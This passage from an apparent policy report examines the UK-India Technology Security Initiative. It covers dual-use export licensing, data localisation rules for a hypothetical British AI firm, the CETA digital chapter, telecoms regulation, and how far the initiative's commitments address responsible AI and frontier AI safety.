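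They propose adding more of the TSI's technologies to the Indian open licence, including those under entries 3E002 and 3D006. They also propose considering India for any expansion of GEA001, the general authorisation that Britain then used for a small group of low-risk countries.

The British government has since revised both licences without making either change. The Indian licence of December 2025 includes neither entry. In June 2026 the ECJU merged GEA001 into the new dual-use licence and added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories as destinations, as Baker McKenzie's *UK Introduces New Open General Export Licence for Dual-Use Items* explains. The ECJU expects this to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year, according to National Law Review's *The UK’s New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licene* (2026). That is a useful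 reduction from the 10,921 decisions officials made in 2025, but it does not help companies selling to India.

Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, does not explain India's absence. India joined in 2017, whereas Singapore, Chile and Uruguay are not members.

The open licence for India has also changed little since before the TSI. Its list of technology closely follows the one in the UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Technology for Dual-Use Items)* (2022), with a few more exceptions. The earlier licence allowed exports to many countries, including India, until the government revoked it in July 2023.

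Chaudhuri and colleagues report that British academics find export controls "extremely onerous" when they try to work with Indian universities. Companies can usually tell licensing officials what their product is and how the customer will use it, but researchers often cannot because they are still developing the technology. The ECJU exempts work at technology readiness levels 1 and 2, the earliest stages, but Chaudhuri and colleagues call the boundary "fairly subjective". Two universities could therefore classify similar projects differently.

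Chaudhuri and colleagues also compare Britain with the United States, but on different grounds from the trade associations. They say the American ITAR rules are difficult to comply with but more predictable than Britain's, because applicants can study a long record of earlier decisions. Britain's present export control legislation dates only from 2002. ITAR covers military items, while techUK and CII mainly discuss dual-use exports, so the American system can be hard to comply with for military items and still be generous for dual-use ones.

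Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend creating a body within the TSI similar to the iCET's Strategic Trade Dialogue, in which India's foreign secretary met American under-secretaries. They also recommend workshops on export controls, like those that think tanks, industry bodies and government departments ran together under the iCET. Workshops would be the easiest of these changes to make because they need no new licence. People in biotechnology told Chaudhuri and colleagues that clearly defined projects would also help, presumably because officials could then assess a specific use and recipient.

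In 2024 the governments promised a mechanism to address licensing problems, and in Vision 2035 they promised an export dialogue. Whatever progress they have made on either, a British firm still needs an individual licence to send the processor design in the example to India.

### Russia and the case for caution

The British government has reason to hesitate over sharing technology because India follows a policy of strategic autonomy, keeping good relations with rival powers instead of joining one side. Chatham House's *Modi visit marks elevation of India–UK relationship, but risks and ambiguities remain* (2025) argues that India's close ties with Russia and Iran deter cooperation in the most sensitive areas, including technology transfers. The institute's earlier article on the trade agreement says that India's reliance on Russia for arms and energy, and on China for trade, may lead Britain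 to restrict transfers and joint production. It also predicts "stringent end-user requirements", or strict conditions on who may use a technology and for what.

Both articles concern the relationship as a whole, and neither gives an example of British technology reaching Russia through India. India's export policy, however, shows how differently the two governments see Russia. IndBiz's *Government eases export rules for dual-use goods to foreign subsidiaries* (2024) reports that India made it easier for its companies to transfer certain dual-use items to their subsidiaries in 41 countries, including Britain, the United States and Russia.

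Some evidence favours a more open approach. Bajpaee told the Lords committee that Russia's share of India's arms imports had fallen from about 72% in 2010–2014 to about 36% in 2019–2023, and that India had placed no major defence orders with Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. However, more than half of the equipment India's forces use is still Russian in origin, so the military relationship will last for years. India has also tightened its own export controls. Exporters of several emerging technologies, including cryogenic systems, have had to follow new licensing rules since October 2025, according to India Briefing's *India Expands Export Controls with New SCOMET Category 7 for Emerging Technologies*.

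If British conditions on technology exports are too strict, Indian buyers may go elsewhere, and Britain would then have less influence over what they do. Bajpaee said that India likes buying from Russia partly because Russia supplies sensitive technology without restricting its use.

Under an open licence, officials would lose the chance to examine each recipient before an export, but they could still audit the exporter's records and suspend or revoke its right to use the licence. The government could also open only some chip technology. For example, it could add the less advanced processor cores under 3E002 to the Indian licence and keep individual checks on software for gate-all-around chips. techUK and CII ask for both together, which makes their request harder to grant.

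## Data rules, AI regulation and the place of AI safety

Much AI software can be exported without a licence, but most of it needs data, and both countries regulate where personal data can be sent. Small companies can find these rules harder to manage than large companies do.

### A British fraud-detection firm in India

Suppose a payments company in Mumbai wants to buy an AI fraud-detection service from a small firm in Leeds. The software has to examine Indian customers' payment records. The Leeds firm would like to run it on its servers in Britain and keep the records to retrain its model.

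India's general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. When the government issued detailed rules in November 2025, it gave businesses 18 months to meet the main duties, which therefore apply from May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 let a company send sensitive data such as bank details abroad if the recipient protects them equally well and either the customer has consented or the company needs the transfer to carry out its contract with the customer.

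Payment records are subject to a stricter rule. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has required payment companies to store them only in India. Requirements to store or process certain data in the country where they were collected are called data localisation. A company may process a payment abroad, but it must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. The Leeds firm could therefore check payments in Britain but could not build up a collection of them there. To retrain its model, it would have to rent servers in India or ask the client to run the training.

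British law also applies, because the firm handles the data in Britain. The firm must keep the data secure and use them only as its client instructs. Further rules apply if it sends data about people in Britain to India, perhaps so that engineers in Bengaluru can label examples of fraud. India was not on Britain's list of approved destinations when the two countries signed CETA. To send data to a country not on the list, a firm normally signs a standard contract issued by the British regulator and checks that protection there will not be materially lower than in Britain. This adds paperwork but does not require the firm to put its servers in any particular place.

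techUK and CII report that restrictions on data flows and "regulatory ambiguity" cause problems for British technology companies in India, especially small ones. They name no particular rule and give no estimate of the cost, so the complaint is hard to measure. The example suggests what the ambiguity could be. Under the 2025 rules, the Indian government can require the most significant users of personal data to keep specified types of it in India. A British supplier could sign a contract with such a company and later find that it needs Indian servers.

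In *Written evidence* to the House of Lords committee examining CETA, the economist Borchert explained that a firm's size matters because part of the cost of local storage may be fixed, and a multinational can spread that part over much larger revenues.

The associations propose events to introduce small technology firms to large companies, and suggest that the two sides could use them to agree by contract who is responsible for complying with local data rules. This would remove some uncertainty before a firm enters the market. But the rules would stay the same, and a small supplier might have to accept whatever terms a large client offered.

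The associations do not discuss the reasons for strict rules. The Reserve Bank wanted unrestricted access to payment data to supervise the companies handling them. In biotechnology, Chaudhuri and colleagues say joint work on gene sequencing can succeed only if the two countries set up a robust framework for storing and managing the data securely. Patients may be unwilling to contribute their genomes without one.

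### What CETA settles

CETA came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Business Wales' *UK-India free trade agreement is now in effect* (2026). Its digital chapter gives the Leeds firm some help. *UK-India CETA Chapter 12* (2025), the UK government's summary, lists support for the legal recognition of electronic contracts and a ban on forcing software owners to transfer or disclose their source code, which may be a small AI company's most valuable asset.

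The two governments postponed the decision on data. Borchert points out that CETA does not prohibit data localisation, which leaves businesses uncertain about future Indian requirements. *India-UK CETA* (2025), a note by the Indian law firm JSA, adds that the chapter recognises India's freedom to keep such rules and gives the Reserve Bank's payment rules as an example. Personal data leaving Britain remain subject to British data protection law.

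According to the newsletter analysis *India-UK CETA*, Britain has an "opportunity to negotiate" if India later signs a trade agreement with another partner that includes provisions on personal data protection, cross-border flows or localisation. Britain can then require consultations on adding similar provisions to CETA, but India would not have to agree to them. The newsletter contrasts this with a clause in a digital agreement between Singapore and Australia that extends source code protection to algorithms as soon as a condition is met.

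ORF America's *India-UK Trade Deal Sets a New Benchmark for India’s Digital Trade* predicted that India's talks with the European Union and the United States would influence its data terms with Britain. India's trade agreement with the EU could be the first test of that prediction. India and the EU had still not agreed on data flows in May 2025. They announced the end of their negotiations on 27 January 2026, too late for the Lords committee to compare the deals in detail (WiredGov, 2026).

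JSA says the clause applies when a country concludes another agreement after CETA has taken effect, but the EU announcement came almost six months before CETA took effect. Britain's right to consultations could therefore depend on whether "concludes" means finishing the talks or signing the treaty. It also depends on whether India accepted any data rules with the EU.

For now, the Leeds firm can sign its contract electronically and keep its source code private, but it still cannot store Indian payment records in Britain.

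### Different rules for telecoms and AI

techUK and CII also want the two governments to deal with differences in telecoms regulation. One concerns over-the-top (OTT) communication services, which are apps such as WhatsApp that carry messages and calls over the internet. Regulators have to decide how far such an app should meet the obligations of a phone company. The associations suggest classifying services by what they do, which would let a regulator treat a calling app differently from a video service.

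The other difference concerns standard essential patents, which cover inventions that manufacturers must use to comply with a technical standard such as 5G. A patent owner can demand a high price because manufacturers have no alternative, and a manufacturer can use the invention while refusing to pay. The associations want Britain and India to align their policies on licensing these patents so that the terms are transparent and accessible to small firms. The issue will become more pressing if joint research under the TSI produces inventions that are included in the 6G standard.

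techUK and CII attribute both differences to national priorities, the maturity of the two markets and legal traditions. They do not set out either country's rules or identify a product that the differences have delayed. Their proposal is a group within the TSI to discuss contested areas of regulation, which seems proportionate to evidence of this kind. CETA's telecoms chapter mostly addresses another problem. The UK government describes it as guaranteeing suppliers fair access to telecoms markets and facilities.

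The associations also complain that testing standards for telecoms equipment are incompatible. They suggest a forum whose work would include coordinating the test facilities of Britain's SONIC Labs and India's Centre for Development of Telematics. The governments had already promised a partnership between those two bodies in 2024, so this part of the forum's work would mainly help carry out an existing commitment.

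The associations' main concern about AI is assurance, which means the testing, auditing and certification intended to show that a system is reliable and complies with the rules. They say Britain and India have no mutually recognised way of doing this. A company selling diagnostic software might pay for an audit in Britain and then find that an Indian hospital or regulator disregarded it. With mutual recognition, the company could use the same results in both countries, if each government trusted the other's testers.

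techUK and CII would give the job of developing compatible approaches to the planned UK-India AI centre, working with an existing group on responsible AI and with experts convened by the British High Commission. They propose three principles:

- Companies should scale their precautions to the harms that a particular use of AI could cause.
- Governance should focus on preventing "demonstrated and systemic AI harms".
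- Responsibility should depend on a system's intended and reasonably expected uses, and those best able to manage a risk should be accountable for it.

These principles would work fairly well for a lender's credit model. Its use is known, auditors can measure whether it treats similar applicants differently, and the lender and developer can divide responsibility. The principles are less suitable for a very capable general-purpose model, whose developer may neither intend nor expect its worst uses. A rule that requires demonstrated harm would also give regulators little reason to act against a severe danger before it caused damage. The word "systemic" might cover some such dangers, but the associations do not define it. The principles also suit the associations' members, who would face fewer duties over hypothetical risks.

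### What the governments promised on AI

"AI safety" can refer either to responsible AI, which deals with fairness, bias, reliability and accountability in systems in ordinary use, or to frontier AI safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable models, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. The AI section of the UK government's July 2024 factsheet opens with a promise to work towards "safe, responsible, human-centric and trustworthy AI", which could include both, but the specific commitments are narrower.

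| Commitment in the factsheet | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Bias detection challenges, a conference on bias, and a platform for developing and testing ways to reduce it | Responsible AI |
| Steps towards a joint Centre for Responsible AI | Responsible AI |
| Making the two countries' AI governance frameworks more compatible | Could cover either; no subject specified |
| Cooperation in the G20, the UN and the Global Partnership on AI; welcome for the UK's AI Safety Summit | Closest to frontier safety, but no joint project |
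| Policy exchange on applications of AI | Mainly use of AI |
| Knowledge sharing on models, applications and data governance | Mainly research and use; some responsible AI possible |
| Research partnerships, links between AI centres and an expert report on further cooperation | Research |
| Trade missions | Commerce |

The commitments on bias are the most detailed. *Digital Policy Alert's Adopted UK-India Technology Security Initiative*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives only the elimination of bias as the TSI's aim for AI systems. That is too narrow a summary of the whole AI programme, but eliminating bias is the programme's clearest commitment to making AI systems behave better.

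Progress on that commitment is hard to find. A year after the launch, techUK and CII were still asking the governments to implement the bias-testing platform. Outlook Business' *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing* reports that the Indian government is working with academic institutions on its own tests for developers to apply to their products. These could become part of a joint platform, but the report does not connect them with the TSI.

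### The centre that lost "Responsible" from its name

In 2024 the Centre for Responsible AI was at an early stage of planning. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Indian Institute of Science and the universities of Southampton and Oxford were to recommend how to create it. The governments said it would consist of British and Indian experts from universities and industry, but they did not publish a list of its duties.

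By July 2025, the governments had dropped the word "Responsible". In Vision 2035, published on the Indian prime minister's website, PMIndia (2025), they proposed a "joint centre for AI" to promote "trusted real world AI innovations and widespread adoption". They linked it to economic growth and to open-source tools for businesses. Their statement on the TSI's first anniversary also referred to trusted innovation, according to Lokmat Times' *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025).

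The word "responsible" reappeared that October, when the prime ministers welcomed the Joint Centre for AI. The UK government text gives the centre's purpose as advancing "responsible and trustworthy AI" in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. In the April 2026 debate, Narayan listed its fields as healthcare, climate, energy, agriculture and finance, according to the transcript from Westminster Brief. He added that the centre would help other parts of the TSI, including telecoms, to adopt AI safely.

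None of these official texts explains the change of name. They shift the emphasis from a centre devoted to responsible AI to one that develops and spreads AI applications and is expected to do so responsibly. They do not prove that the governments removed any duty, because the earlier plan had no published mandate to compare with the new one. A programme of work would show whether more than the name has changed. The centre would still be doing responsible AI if, for example, it tested a diagnostic tool for errors in different groups of patients before hospitals used it, but not if its projects consisted only of building such tools.

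The early record leans towards adoption. Aldridge told MPs that the first UK-India conference on AI opportunities under the TSI took place in Bengaluru in February 2025. The factsheet included a promise of a conference on AI bias, and it is unclear whether the Bengaluru event was meant to fulfil it. At the foreign ministers' review in June 2026, India's foreign ministry reported key outcomes in education, critical minerals and maritime security, but not in AI, according to IANS's *India and the United Kingdom share a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026).

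### Frontier safety and the two national institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. India announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025, six months after the TSI's launch and too late to be given a role in the factsheet. Vision 2035 and the prime ministers' statement of October 2025 came later, but neither mentions either institute. They also don't provide for joint tests of frontier models or for sharing reports of serious AI incidents.

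The nearest commitment is in the security chapter of Vision 2035, where the governments promised a partnership under the TSI on "secure development of emerging technologies". That could include protecting AI models from theft or attack, but the sentence is in a passage on cyber security and doesn't mention any AI project.

India has been more specific with Japan. In a 2026 text published by PMIndia, the two countries' leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation on the security of AI systems, particularly in critical infrastructure, and endorsed risk-based safeguards. This falls short of joint testing of frontier models, but it suggests that India has no general objection to including AI security in a bilateral agreement.

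Britain and India discuss frontier risks in larger groups. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, both signed a declaration that covered misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them. Both also nominated experts to the panel that advises on the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on such risks. This work began outside the TSI, although the governments welcomed the summit's outcomes in the factsheet. The two institutes could also work together outside the TSI, since neither needs its permission to exchange test methods.

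The AI Security Institute's move to the Cabinet Office, where the British NSA's staff work, might make it easier for the two countries' NSAs to include the institute in their plans for the TSI.

Of the assessors, Aldridge comes closest to praising the TSI on safety. He told MPs that he found it "compelling" that its approach to AI "emphasises governance as well as innovation". The factsheet shows that governance is at least an intention. He called it vital to have a democratic partner with whom Britain could exchange expertise on "safety and bias testing". The governments have made commitments on bias, but safety testing was something he wanted from the partnership, and he gave no example of it. He also said the Joint Centre for AI would advance AI in telecoms and telecoms security, which is mainly the task of the Connectivity and Innovation Centre.

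Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss AI as an industrial matter. They report that AI and semiconductors need to be closely linked because training models is expensive and has a large carbon footprint. One expert told them that the two countries would have to find ways to make money from AI other than chatbots. They suggest shared infrastructure inspired by Stargate, the large American data centre project, with India making affordable chips and Britain contributing research. They also mention using AI to discover drugs and study nutrition.

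They do not discuss AI safety, including bias testing and frontier risks. They were looking for ambitious projects that could justify the NSAs' attention, so the omission indicates what they and the people they met thought most worth pursuing. They did not set out to check whether the TSI includes safety work, so the omission does not establish that it lacks any. The official documents are better evidence on that point, since the governments used them to list what they intended to do together. Even there, an omission shows only that the governments made no public commitment, and officials may still discuss frontier risks in private.
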